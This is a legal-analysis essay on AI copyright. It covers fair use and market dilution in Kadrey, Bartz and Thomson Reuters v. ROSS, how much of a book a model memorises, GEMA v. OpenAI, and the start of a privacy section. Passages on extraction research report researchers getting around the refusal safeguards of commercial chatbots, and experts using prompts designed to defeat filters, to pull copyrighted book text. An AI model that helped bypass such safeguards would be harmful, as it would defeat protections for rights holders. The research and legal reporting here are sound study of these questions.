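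Chhabria's view that models differ from people also helped Meta under the first factor. Law professors supporting the authors argued that a model trained on a book is like a person reading it, so Meta's copying had the same purpose as the books. Chhabria disagreed, because predicting missing words is "not how a human reads a book". He also considered a professor who copies a book for a student, who then does great things with what it taught. He reasoned that the professor helps one person, while Meta was building a tool that anyone could use to write, do research or develop software. He concluded that the first factor favoured Meta.

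The tool's enormous reach therefore counted in Meta's favor under the first factor, but in Chhabria's view it will usually count against AI companies under the fourth. These positions are consistent because the same tool can help the public create new works and also reduce what existing authors earn. Comparing the tool to one pupil obscures both effects, since one pupil adds little to the world's writing and takes few sales from other authors.

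### Why Meta won anyway

Despite these views, Chhabria granted Meta summary judgment on the training claim, because these authors had hardly argued dilution and had no real evidence of it.

They had relied on two other kinds of harm. First, they said that Llama could reproduce text from their books. But even with prompts designed to extract that text, neither side's expert got more than 50 tokens from any of the books. Second, they said that Meta had deprived them of the fees they could have charged for training licences. Chhabria rejected this theory as circular, because anyone who relies on fair use has not paid for a licence. If the missing fee counted as harm, the fourth factor would always favour the copyright owner.

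The authors had not mentioned dilution in their complaint or in their own motion for summary judgment. One of their experts briefly discussed reports of AI-generated books flooding Amazon. Meta's expert had looked at sales and found no discernible effect on the authors' books in the period shortly after Meta released Llama 3. Chhabria listed what he still did not know:

- whether Llama could write such books at all
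- whether they competed with these particular authors' books
- how many sales they took
- how the threat would compare if developers could not copy the authors' books

He admitted that his conclusion might be in "significant tension with reality". He also said that the issue would have gone to trial if there had been any evidence of dilution that a jury could use.

The ruling binds only the thirteen authors, because it came before the judge had decided whether they could represent a wider class. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Meta prevails on fair use in AI training in Kadrey v. Meta* (2025) described Chhabria's remarks on dilution as dicta, as many lawyers have since. This is correct, because Meta would have won whether or not the law counts dilution as market harm. But the next group of authors can use Chhabria's list of questions to gather evidence before summary judgment.

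### One teacher and one model

A hypothetical example illustrates the disagreement between Alsup and Chhabria. Suppose readers buy 1,000,000 romance novels a year and choose among 2,000 titles by human authors, so the average title sells 500 copies. A teacher has 30 pupils a year for 30 years, or 900 in total. If one in a hundred becomes a romance novelist, and each of those nine publishes five books, her pupils will write 45 novels. Over 45 years, that averages one new novel a year.

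Suppose that 10,000 people each use a model to produce one romance novel a month, which makes 120,000 a year. Most of these books are poor, and on average each sells only a hundredth as many copies as a human author's novel. Together they sell as many copies as 1,200 human-written novels.

Let D be the number of copies readers buy each year, H the number of existing human titles, M the number of new rival titles, and q the appeal of a rival title relative to an existing one. If D stays the same, the average sales of an existing title are:

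S = D / (H + qM)

| New rival titles in a year | qM | Average sales of an existing title |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 500 |
| 1 by the former pupils of one teacher | 1 | just under 500 |
| 120,000 from a model trained on copyrighted novels | 1,200 | about 313 |
| 120,000 from a model trained only on novels out of copyright | 600 | about 385 |
| 1,000 by the former pupils of 1,000 teachers | 1,000 | about 333 |

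The second and third rows illustrate Chhabria's objection. The average novelist loses less than one sale a year to one teacher's pupils and about 187 to one model.

But Chhabria also wrote that the right comparison is with a world in which companies had trained their models without copyrighted books, not a world without models. The fourth row assumes that novels from such a model would be half as appealing. The average novelist would then have lost about 115 sales anyway, and only the other 72 would be due to the copying. If the two models wrote equally well, the copying would have caused no dilution. This may be the hardest part for authors to prove, because it requires evidence about a model that the company probably never built.

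The last row poses a problem for Chhabria's argument. Alsup was writing about schoolchildren in general, so his comparison covers the pupils of many teachers. In this example, the former pupils of 1,000 teachers reduce the average novelist's sales almost as much as the model does, yet copyright law gives the novelist no claim against any of them. A large number of competing books therefore cannot be a legal wrong in itself.

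Chhabria needs more than scale to distinguish training a model from teaching schoolchildren. One difference is that Meta made copies that required a legal justification. Another follows from his view that copyright exists mainly to preserve the incentive for human beings to create. If 1,000 former pupils publish novels, each novelist earns less but more people are writing, whereas fewer people may write if a model's output has the same effect on sales.

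The example probably overstates the harm in one respect. It keeps total sales fixed, but very cheap novels might attract people who would otherwise have bought none.

### The Justice Department and Joan Didion

On 1 September 2026 the US Department of Justice filed a statement of interest in the OpenAI litigation in New York. Federal law lets the department give a court its views even when the government is not a party to the case, and the judge is free to ignore them. The department argued that training language models on copyrighted works is fair use and that market dilution is not a relevant harm. Sag, whose brief in the litigation supports neither side, broadly agreed with the filing and called it a "huge victory for OpenAI".

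The department answered Chhabria with a comparison to Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how the sentences worked. It suggested that, by Chhabria's logic, she would have owed Hemingway money every time she published, because her training and her later writing would be a single use and her books competed with his.

Didion is a better example than the schoolchildren because typing out a story copies it, which reading does not, so she might have needed a defence such as fair use. But she would not have been liable under Chhabria's reasoning. He wrote that when someone produces competing works one at a time, the harm from dilution is unlikely to be large enough to matter, and Didion's books can hardly have taken many sales from Hemingway's.

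The department could reply that the fourth factor also covers what would happen if the conduct became widespread. Thousands of young writers typing out Hemingway might produce many rivals. Chhabria considered widespread conduct and still thought the effect would be small, but he did not explain why the small effects of many individual writers could not add up to a large one.

The department's argument about genre is harder to answer. Copyright does not protect a genre, so a romance novelist who loses readers to other romance novels has lost nothing she owned. According to Sag, the department took this point from Edward Lee's article *Copyright Dilution Under Constitutional Scrutiny*. Chhabria accepted a similar point under the first factor when he declined to hold Llama's ability to imitate the authors' styles against Meta, because nobody can own a style. Under the fourth factor, however,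 he was willing to count competition from books that resemble the originals only in subject or genre.

Chhabria defended his theory of dilution by arguing that the competing books benefit from protected expression even if they contain none. In *Sega v. Accolade*, the court treated competition from Accolade's games as legitimate. Chhabria distinguished the case because Accolade's games gained nothing from the creative parts of Sega's code. Language models, he wrote, produce better text because they trained on authors' choices of words, word order and syntax. His theory therefore depends on the claim that training exploits an author's expression, which Charlesworth accepts and Sag disputes. A judge who agrees with Sag that only communicating the expression to the public matters would have little reason to give weight to dilution.

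The statute's wording gives Chhabria some support. Under the fourth factor, courts consider how the use affects a work's value or potential market, and the statute does not require the competing works to infringe. But judges have never counted every effect. For example, if a parody or a savage review destroys demand for a book, the Supreme Court does not treat that as harm under this factor.

The department also wanted judges to analyse training and output as entirely separate uses. An author could then sue over output that copied her book, but output that did not copy it would never count against the training. Sag thought this "a little bit too categorical". He imagined a model trained only on the Harry Potter novels that reliably produced new stories closely reproducing J.K. Rowling's characters and plots. He wrote that it would be artificial to ignore those stories when judging the copying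 that made them possible. His exception is for infringing output, so it does not make dilution a valid theory, but it does mean that opponents of dilution need a better reason than the separation of training from output.

The department also criticized Chhabria for writing about dilution "without the benefit of briefing". This is only partly fair. The authors' lawyers had barely raised the subject, but Meta argued at a hearing that dilution should not count, and law professors supporting Meta made the same argument in a brief that Chhabria cited.

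Other critics doubt that the harm will be as great as Chhabria feared. Authors Alliance is a nonprofit that represents writers who want their work to reach a wide audience, and its *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now* (2025) argued that AI so far tends to enhance people's efforts to research, learn and create rather than replace them. That could be true of writers as a group even if AI hurt a little-known romance novelist's sales, which is why Chhabria wanted evidence about particular kinds of book.

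### A machine that can "think like a lawyer"

Four weeks after the department's filing, the Third Circuit decided *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*. ROSS had pointed the judges to the department's statement, and Thomson Reuters had replied that it did not help ROSS's defence, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. The case had begun in 2020, before the release of ChatGPT. Early in the case, the description of ROSS's software as a learner had mattered a good deal.

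In 2023 the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, wrote that ROSS's copying was transformative if its software "only studied the language patterns in the headnotes" to learn how to produce quotations from judicial opinions. He left a jury to decide whether the software did that, as Morrison Foerster's *Reuters v. ROSS* explains.

Bibas (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, acknowledged that he had been wrong and granted Thomson Reuters summary judgment on fair use. *Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use*, a summary by the law firm Jenner & Block, quotes his finding that the use was not transformative because using the headnotes to build a legal research tool that would compete with Westlaw was not a further purpose. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, complained that the opinion barely engaged with the relevant precedents, but thought the finding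 of market harm might not be entirely unreasonable, since ROSS had openly set out to compete.

ROSS's lawyer, Mark Davies, returned to the comparison with a learner at the appeal hearing on 11 June 2026. According to the transcript of *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, 2026), he told the judges that ROSS had taught its machine "how to think like a lawyer". As evidence, he said that ROSS had trained it on only 0.08 per cent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, but that it could answer any sort of legal question because it had learned how legal terms relate to one another.

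The judges were more interested in what customers would get. Judge Emil Bove repeatedly asked how using ROSS would differ from logging into Westlaw, and complained of "a lot of dancing". Davies eventually said that for a user who wants to find a case, the two products are "at some level" the same. He agreed that ROSS was a direct competitor, but added that copyright law does not exist to prevent competition. When Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves asked whether ROSS could have written its training questions from the judicial opinions themselves, which anyone may copy, Davies conceded that it could.

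Montgomery-Reeves wrote the decision against ROSS on 29 September. She called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case" and recounted evidence of commercial rivalry. ROSS had run advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw and charged similar prices, and some law firms had switched. Justia's *U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit* (2026), a collection of case summaries, reports that the court found a highly commercial use with minimal transformative purpose, substantial copying, and harm to both the value of Thomson Reuters's work and its potential markets.

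Whether ROSS's machine thought like a lawyer did not matter. If ROSS had instead hired law students, trained them with copied headnotes and sold their research as a cheaper alternative to Westlaw, the students would have learned to think like lawyers, but ROSS would still have had to justify the copies. In the real case, human drafters working for ROSS's contractors did the copying, putting the text of 2,243 headnotes into their memos before any software learned from them.

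The decision does not settle whether dilution counts, because ROSS's program wrote no new text and so could not flood any market with competing works. The program's effect on Thomson Reuters was much more direct, since a law firm that subscribed to ROSS might cancel Westlaw.

Still, the result is a problem for the view that only infringing output can harm a market, because ROSS's users never saw the headnotes. Sag and his co-authors had told the Third Circuit that copyright does not protect anyone against competition as such, but the court ruled against ROSS anyway. Lawyers for authors can now argue that a product may harm the market for the works it was trained on even if its output copies none of them. Lawyers for AI companies can answer that ROSS was selling a substitute for the service that contained the headnotes, while a general-purpose chatbot is not a substitute for any particular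 novel.

Commentators are divided over *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, a post for the Copyright Alliance, sees a warning for chatbot makers. Authors Alliance, in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), calls the decision a disservice to fair use and thinks the judges misapplied merger, the doctrine that copyright does not protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea.

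### Lost sales and lost licences

The Copyright Alliance's *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* had already called Alsup's comparison absurd, citing the speed and scale of generative AI and its "super-human ability" to memorise and regurgitate works. Chhabria gave the first two reasons too. The third describes a different harm, in which readers get the original text from the model and don't need to buy it. That would be a serious problem for an AI company, but the plaintiffs in *Bartz* had not alleged that Claude gave users infringing copies, and those in *Kadrey* could not get more than a few lines out of Llama.

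After the *ROSS* decision, the Copyright Alliance filed a brief supporting the authors and publishers who are suing OpenAI. The brief argues that the law recognises market harm from AI training, and that OpenAI is wrong to rely on *Kadrey* and *Bartz*. It emphasises licensing, and its examples of a working market include OpenAI's agreements with the Associated Press and the publisher Axel Springer, and Amazon's with the *New York Times*. On this argument, the harm is that a company took without payment what others have paid for, whether or not its model produces large numbers of competing works.

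The comparison with schoolchildren is weak here because publishers sell licences to train models but don't sell licences for a child to learn from a book she already has. But AI companies may be buying those licences partly because they fear losing in court. If so, it would be circular to use the sales to prove that the law requires a licence. Chhabria raised this objection to the same theory.

New York may be a better place to make the argument than California. The Second Circuit counted lost licence fees as harm in *Texaco*, the photocopying case that binds the New York judge, because publishers had a workable system for selling licences. Bibas also held in 2025 that the effect on a potential market for AI training data was enough, in a passage Sag quotes.

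It is unclear how well such a system would work for language models. Meta's head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on book licences, but the company found that publishers generally did not hold the necessary rights, and only one quoted a price. Sag argues that licensing could never cover the trillions of tokens that the most advanced models require. Chhabria expected publishers to acquire the rights and sell them in bulk once AI companies had no free alternative. If Judge Sidney Stein, who is hearing the New York cases, accepts that a licensing market exists or is likely to develop, the authors could win the fourth factor without showing that any reader chose a machine-written book over one of theirs.

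## Memorising: does a model contain a copy?

Copyright owners object to the trained model itself, as well as to the market harm its use can cause. If the model's parameters contain a copy of a song, the company made that copy during training and makes another whenever it duplicates the model, even if no user asks for the song.

Comparing models with people favours the AI company on this question. A person who learns a poem by heart doesn't infringe copyright, though she may need the poet's permission to print the poem or recite it on stage. If she saves the poem on her laptop, she makes a copy. Saying that a model has "memorised" a poem likens it to a person remembering the poem, though it may be closer to a laptop storing a copy.

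Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, call "memorising" an unfortunate word because it suggests a person studying for an exam. Engineers say a model has memorised a passage if training has led it to give that sequence of words, or one very close to it, an unusually high probability. For example, English grammar allows many continuations after "Mr. and Mrs. Durs", but Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, gives by far the highest probability at each step to the next word of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

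Nobody can yet identify which numbers in a model's file hold a particular passage. Researchers therefore usually test for memorisation by extraction, which means prompting a model to output text from its training data. A teacher similarly checks whether a pupil knows a poem by giving her the first line and waiting for the second. A failed test proves little in either case, since a different prompt might have worked.

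### Fifty tokens and a thousand attempts

In the standard test, a researcher takes 100 tokens from a book, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it outputs the other 50 exactly. Fifty tokens are about 37 English words. Much shorter matches may be coincidences, because common phrases turn up in any fluent text (Cooper, 2026, *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*).

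Chatbots usually choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt can succeed once and fail the next time. The probability p of getting the whole passage in one attempt is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

If the model gives every correct token a probability of 0.9, p is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. The probability of getting the passage at least once in n attempts is:

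1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. People who tried 1,000 times would average one success each, but more than a third of them would get none. The chance is just under 10 per cent with 100 attempts and about 95 per cent with 3,000. The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and the prompt and settings stay the same.

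If a model reproduces a passage from a novel once in 1,000 attempts, that is very strong evidence that it has memorised the passage. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested Llama 3.1 70B on a novel published after Meta had trained the model. Apart from stock text such as the copyright notice, the most likely passage had a probability of about 1 in 10 quadrillion. A probability of 1 in 1,000 is ten trillion times as high. It would still be of little use to someone hoping to read a novel for free, because she would need the novel itself to tell which output was right.

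### Two hundred books

The same study covered 200 books and 14 models whose parameters anyone can download. The researchers drew 100 of the books at random from Books3, the pirated collection that Meta and others used for training. They chose the other 100 to include popular titles, obscure ones and books by the authors who sued Meta in *Kadrey*. They moved a 100-token window through each book ten characters at a time, which made about 27,000 tests for *The Great Gatsby*. They calculated p directly from the probabilities a model assigned to each token, so they did not have to prompt it thousands of times at each position. They counted a passage as extractable if p was at least 0.001.

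Most of the models had memorised little of most of the books, but there were large exceptions. The table gives the share of each book that lay within passages the model would output with at least the stated probability.

| Model and book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
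| Llama 1 65B, *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B, *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Books3 contains both novels, and the developers of all three models trained on it, so a model does not necessarily memorise a book just because it is in the dataset. Repetition matters a great deal, and people quote *Harry Potter* online far more often than *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by the lead plaintiff in *Kadrey*. But repetition cannot fully explain the difference, since the two Llama models memorised very different amounts of the same book.

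An average does not show how much memorisation varies between books. A defendant could fairly quote the finding that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6 per cent of randomly chosen passages from Books3, but the model had also memorised essentially all of George Orwell's *1984*.

Cooper and colleagues then tried to extract a whole book at once. They gave the model the opening words "Mr. and Mrs. D", used a setting that searches for the most likely continuation, and generated a nearly exact copy of the 304-page *Harry Potter* novel. The copy scored 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Most of the differences were in formatting, or in spellings such as "Mom" for "Mum". The researchers helped slightly by inserting the next chapter heading whenever the model stopped.

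They also ran the test on Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books. From a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates, they could extract only famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. This is a warning for plaintiffs that a model that can complete a sentence from a book may have learned the sentence from another source.

The amount extracted also depends on the length of the prompt. The researchers could extract about 12.5 per cent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80 per cent with 800-token prompts. Longer prompts reveal more of what the model has memorised, but only someone who already has the book can supply them.

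The experts in *Kadrey* failed to get more than a few lines out of Llama. That fits the results for *Sandman Slim*, but Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised most of *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Coates, another plaintiff. Different tests might have given the plaintiffs much better evidence.

### Commercial chatbots and a disputed measure

Companies add filters to their commercial models and train the models to refuse requests for copyrighted text. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested whether they could still extract long passages of books from four of these models (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). In their most successful runs, they obtained 95.8 per cent of the first *Harry Potter* novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 per cent from Grok 3 and 4 per cent from GPT-4.1. They had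 to get around the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1, while Gemini and Grok complied with a direct request.

These percentages are not a ranking of the companies, because the researchers used different settings for each model and looked for the ones that worked best. Most of their attempts on eleven copyrighted books yielded 10 per cent of the text or less. Newer models have since replaced all four, and memorisation can differ considerably between versions. Still, the study shows that long passages can be extracted despite safeguards.

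In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (March 2026), Xinyue Liu and three co-authors trained commercial models further on one author's novels, then asked them to write scenes from summaries of other books. They reported that a model could reproduce up to 85 to 90 per cent of a book. Cooper argues that this measure is invalid because it counts any match of five words, such as "two cups on the table", and combines the matches from 100 outputs for every excerpt. The outputs together are about 100 times as long as the book, so many ordinary phrases are bound to match somewhere. The summaries may also have revealed some of the wording.

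Cooper has devised competing measures, but the criticism does not depend on them, because any five-word threshold would need a control experiment. The criticised paper also reports continuous matches hundreds of words long, which Cooper accepts as genuine. Cooper published the criticism after current and prospective plaintiffs asked about citing the paper in court.

### "The Files are in the Computer"

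Cooper and James Grimmelmann had already set out the legal argument in *The Files are in the Computer* (2025). It runs roughly as follows:

1. A model outputs a long passage from a book.
2. The passage is not in the prompt, and it is too long to be a coincidence.
3. The information must therefore be in the model's parameters.
4. Under US law, a material object is a copy if someone has fixed a work in it, by any technique old or new, so that people can get the work back out, if necessary with a machine.
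5. A computer that stores the parameters therefore contains a copy of the passage.

The third step is the strongest. Cooper and Grimmelmann wrote that a model is "not a magical portal" to some other source of text. Their argument doesn't require the passage to be in one place or to look like writing, since a film on a hard disk doesn't look like a film either.

In a popular comparison, the writer Ted Chiang called ChatGPT a blurry JPEG of the web, meaning that it keeps the general picture but loses the detail. Cooper and Grimmelmann refined the comparison by arguing that the blur is uneven and the memorised parts are sharp.

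Andres Guadamuz, quoted by Wolters Kluwer, compares a model with a person learning a poem. He accepts that models can memorise, but objects that the author's exclusive right is over reproduction, not memorising. He is right that the law does not mention memorising, but that does not refute Cooper and Grimmelmann's argument that what engineers call memorising is a kind of reproduction.

He would need to show that a model is like human memory in the respect that explains why the law doesn't regulate memory. One likely reason is that a law against remembering would control thought. Another is that nobody can duplicate a person's memory and send it to strangers. Neither reason applies to a file of parameters. Users downloaded Llama 3.1 70B from a single website 105,029 times in May 2025, according to Cooper and colleagues. If the file contains *Harry Potter*, each download made another copy of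 the novel.

Human memory is also a weaker defence against infringement claims than the poem suggests. In 1976 a federal judge in New York found that George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord" infringed the copyright in "He's So Fine", although Harrison had copied the earlier song subconsciously. The law allowed him to remember the tune but not to publish it as his own. A developer could therefore still be liable for what its model outputs, even if courts treated the model exactly like a person.

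### A copy or a set of ingredients

No US court has yet decided whether a model contains copies of the works it has memorised. Judges have rejected the broader claim that a model is an unauthorised adaptation of everything in its training data. Judge Chhabria called that theory "nonsensical" in an early ruling in *Kadrey*. The Copyright Office, however, considers anything the parameters contain to be a fixed copy.

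Lemley and Cooper expect courts to settle between these two positions and find a copy only where the work is easy to extract. Lemley has represented Meta, Anthropic and Stability AI in copyright cases, but the prediction does not entirely favour his former clients. He and Cooper think a court would probably find that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B contains *Harry Potter*, but would not find that it contains *Sandman Slim*, because thousands of attempts fail to produce that book.

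The difficult cases lie between those two books. Suppose a passage appears once in 1,000 attempts, and the other 999 outputs are all different. Lemley and Cooper point out that if the model "contains" the one matching output, it seems to contain the other 999 too, along with more texts than there are atoms in the universe. They compare the model with Microsoft Word, which can be used to produce any novel but does not contain one, because the user has to type it. They write that "a collection of ingredients is not an end product", and in their view the model holds only the ingredients of the passage.

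The comparison with Word suggests a good test, which is how much of the text the user has to supply. By that test, a model that produces a passage once in 1,000 attempts is unlike Word. Picking the right output from 1,000 takes about ten yes-or-no choices, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so the user supplies very little of a 37-word passage and the model supplies the rest. A passage with a probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion, like the most likely one in the novel Llama had never seen, would take about 53 choices.

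Lemley and Cooper acknowledge a further problem. A passage with a probability of 1 in 1,000 may still be more likely than any alternative, and a program that looks for the most likely continuation would then output it every time. The same file would seem to contain a copy or not, depending on the software used to run it. They also accept that researchers may later find easier ways to extract a book, which is awkward for a legal test of what the file contained when the company made it.

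Even if a court found a copy, the developer might escape liability by arguing that storing the passage was fair use, or that a copy nobody can practically reach is too trivial to count. Both arguments are easier to make for a company that keeps its model on its own servers than for one that publishes the parameters. Lemley and Cooper see no good policy reason to treat open models more harshly, but they think the statute may require it. The remedies could be severe, since US law allows courts to order the destruction of infringing copies.

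### Nine songs in Munich

A German court has decided whether a model contains a copy, a question American courts have not reached. GEMA, which collects royalties for composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in GEMA's favour. RTÉ's *German music body wins copyright case against OpenAI* quotes the central holding, that "both the memorisation in the language models" and the reproduction of the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers infringed copyright.

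Both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics. According to the law firm Bird & Bird's summary, *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, simple questions, such as asking for the text of a named song, were enough to make the model output them. The judges thought the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. They rejected OpenAI's argument that GEMA had to identify the particular data in the model that held each song.

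In a passage translated by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the court described the lyrics as "reproducibly fixed in the models" and said it could leave open how memorisation works in detail. The law firm CMS reports that it did not matter to the court that the songs existed only as probability values spread over many parameters. This view is close to Cooper and Grimmelmann's argument. The court inferred from the model's output that the model contained the lyrics, without asking whether it remembers as a person does.

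OpenAI also relied on the German exception for text and data mining. In *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, Meese (2025) explains that the court applied the exception to the copies OpenAI made in preparing its dataset, but not to the copies in the model. The judges thought that keeping the lyrics themselves in a model went beyond analysis. According to CMS, they also held OpenAI, rather than the users who had asked for the lyrics, responsible for the answers.

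That last holding depends heavily on how simple the prompts were, because a user who asks for a song's lyrics has not tricked the system into producing them. The result might have been different if GEMA had needed thousands of attempts, because the person making them would have contributed much more to the copying.

The ruling is not final. Hogan Lovells' case tracker entry, *GEMA v. OpenAI*, lists an appeal as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. In *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*, a post on his blog TechnoLlama, Guadamuz found parts of the reasoning "genuinely helpful" and others unconvincing, and thought the EU Court of Justice might eventually have to "tidy up the mess".

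The Court of Justice may do so through *Like Company v. Google*, a Hungarian news publisher's dispute with Google over Google's chatbot. A Hungarian court has asked the Court of Justice, among other things, whether training a language model reproduces the texts it uses, and whether the exception for text and data mining applies. The Court of Justice's answers bind German judges too. But the case concerns a chatbot's use of news articles, not song lyrics that a model has demonstrably memorised, so an answer about training in general might not affect the Munich court's reasoning about memorisation.

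### Photographs in London

A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London apparently reached the opposite conclusion. Getty Images, a picture agency, had sued Stability AI over the image-generating model Stable Diffusion. The court held that the model was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs.

The two rulings conflict much less than their results suggest. GEMA named nine songs and showed that the model could output them. Getty, as Wolters Kluwer points out, did not ultimately contend that the trained model contained any specific photograph. Stability had trained the model outside the UK, so Getty argued that making the parameters would have infringed copyright if it had happened there. On that argument, the model could be an infringing copy because of how Stability made it, whether or not it stored any pictures.

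The judge rejected this and held that something that has never contained a copy of a work cannot be an infringing copy of it. She accepted that the parameters do not directly store the pixels of the training images, and that a single image has only a limited effect on them. These findings describe what usually happens in training. They do not rule out memorising a particular picture, which researchers have shown Stable Diffusion can do.

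A judge could therefore accept both results. The London court decided that training on a work does not by itself put a copy of it into the model, while the Munich court decided that nine particular songs were in one company's models. Lemley and Cooper present the rulings as opposites, but they too note that the courts considered different kinds of model and different evidence. In December 2025, the High Court gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". If Getty wins, a model could be an infringing copy in Britain even if it has memorised nothing.

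### Fourteen instances and five million prompts

In the New York litigation, the argument is mostly about how often ChatGPT outputs memorised text. The evidence in OpenAI's motions for summary judgment comes from records of real conversations and from experts' attempts to make the models reproduce the plaintiffs' works. The table gives the main figures as OpenAI's lawyers report them.

| Evidence | Result |
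|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert searched 20 million conversations, with 95 million outputs, for text from the authors' books | 14 instances |
| The authors' side searched 108 million conversations | 31 instances |
| The authors' expert sent more than 5.3 million prompts designed to extract text | longest passage 1,899 words |
| OpenAI's expert searched 20 million conversations for text from the news publishers' articles | 24 instances |
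| The news publishers' experts sent more than 250 million prompts designed to extract text | parts of fewer than 2.6% of the articles |

OpenAI gives the rate for books as 0.00007 per cent, which is 14 passages divided by 20 million conversations. Dividing by the 95 million outputs instead would give about 0.000015 per cent. The longest passage was 122 words, but twelve of the 14 were 32 words or shorter, which would put them below the 37 words that researchers require as proof of memorisation.

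These figures are good evidence that people rarely get the plaintiffs' books from ChatGPT in ordinary use. That helps OpenAI on the fourth fair use factor, under which the plaintiffs might otherwise argue that ChatGPT's answers replace sales of their books.

But the rate is so low partly because, presumably, almost nobody in the sample was asking for the books. If users had asked for a passage from one of the plaintiffs' novels in only 2,000 of the 20 million conversations, 14 successes would be 0.7 per cent of those conversations, or 10,000 times the rate in the brief. Without the number of relevant requests, nobody can tell how often they succeed. A tiny rate can also produce a fair number of copies when a product has so many users. At 14 in 20 million, a billion conversations would include about 700 instances.

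The conversations also reveal little about what the models contain. OpenAI removes repeated passages from its training data, which reduces how much its models memorise. It also trains the models to refuse requests for copyrighted text and runs a filter that checks outputs against passages likely to cause trouble. The filter only stops a passage from reaching the user, so the model can still contain it.

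The experts' prompts are better evidence of what the models have memorised. The authors' expert mostly gave the models passages from the books and told them to continue word for word. The longest result was 1,899 consecutive words of George R.R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones*, about 50 times the length that researchers treat as proof of memorisation. OpenAI's lawyers stress that this is only 0.62 per cent of the novel. That percentage matters to whether anyone would read the output instead of buying the book, but it doesn't weaken the evidence of memorisation, because a match that long would not happen by chance.

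The lawyers describe the 5.3 million prompts as an attempt at "brute force", which suggests that the expert kept repeating himself until something worked. That may be unfair, because the total does not show whether he tried each passage a thousand times or only once. Spread evenly over the 212 books in OpenAI's motion, it comes to 25,000 prompts per book, and Cooper and colleagues ran slightly more tests than that to go through *The Great Gatsby* once. To calculate p, a judge would need the number of attempts and successes for each passage. The length of the longest passage also does not show how much text the expert obtained altogether.

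OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), its brief against the news publishers, similarly argues that the publishers' experts used models and settings unavailable in ChatGPT, and that even where they succeeded they recovered less than 4.4 per cent of an article on average. This objection is fair if the results are used to show what ChatGPT's users see, but much weaker if the question is whether the models contain copies, since a researcher looking for a copy has good reason to switch off whatever hides it. OpenAI's own expert, using prompts designed to defeat the safeguards, recovered an average of 2.3 per cent of 19 works.

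The Authors Guild and its fellow plaintiffs cite an internal OpenAI presentation that described the training objective as making "models want to regurgitate" their training text. The phrase adds little to what both sides already accept, which is that training rewards a model for predicting the exact next word. It does not show how many books the models memorised or how much of each. In the public version of their brief, the plaintiffs' lawyers have redacted most of their account of what ChatGPT reproduces.

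Even strong evidence about *A Game of Thrones* would not help every author in the case. The plaintiffs want to represent a class of authors whose books OpenAI copied, and a class action requires claims that a court can decide together. Claims about downloading fit this well because the court can ask the same yes-or-no question about every book. Cooper and colleagues think claims about memorisation fit badly, since a model can contain nearly all of one book and almost nothing of another by the same author. A court would have to test each model against each book, and might find that a model contained too little of a novel nobody quotes to support its author's claim.

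## Privacy: does a model remember people, listen or keep confidences?

The evidence that a model can contain most of a novel also matters for privacy, because training datasets include web pages with people's names, birthdays and addresses. Copyright doesn't cover a birthday, but European privacy law may let someone demand a correction if a chatbot gets hers wrong. Lawyers in privacy disputes also compare programs that transcribe phone calls to eavesdroppers, and chatbots to confidants.

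### Does a model remember Mia Müller?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers personal data, which is any information relating to an identifiable person. That person can ask an organisation what data it holds about her, make it correct mistakes and sometimes have the data erased. She has no such rights over what other people remember, because the GDPR applies only to computerised processing and organised files. Comparing a model to a human memory rather than a database therefore favours the AI company over a person who wants a correction.

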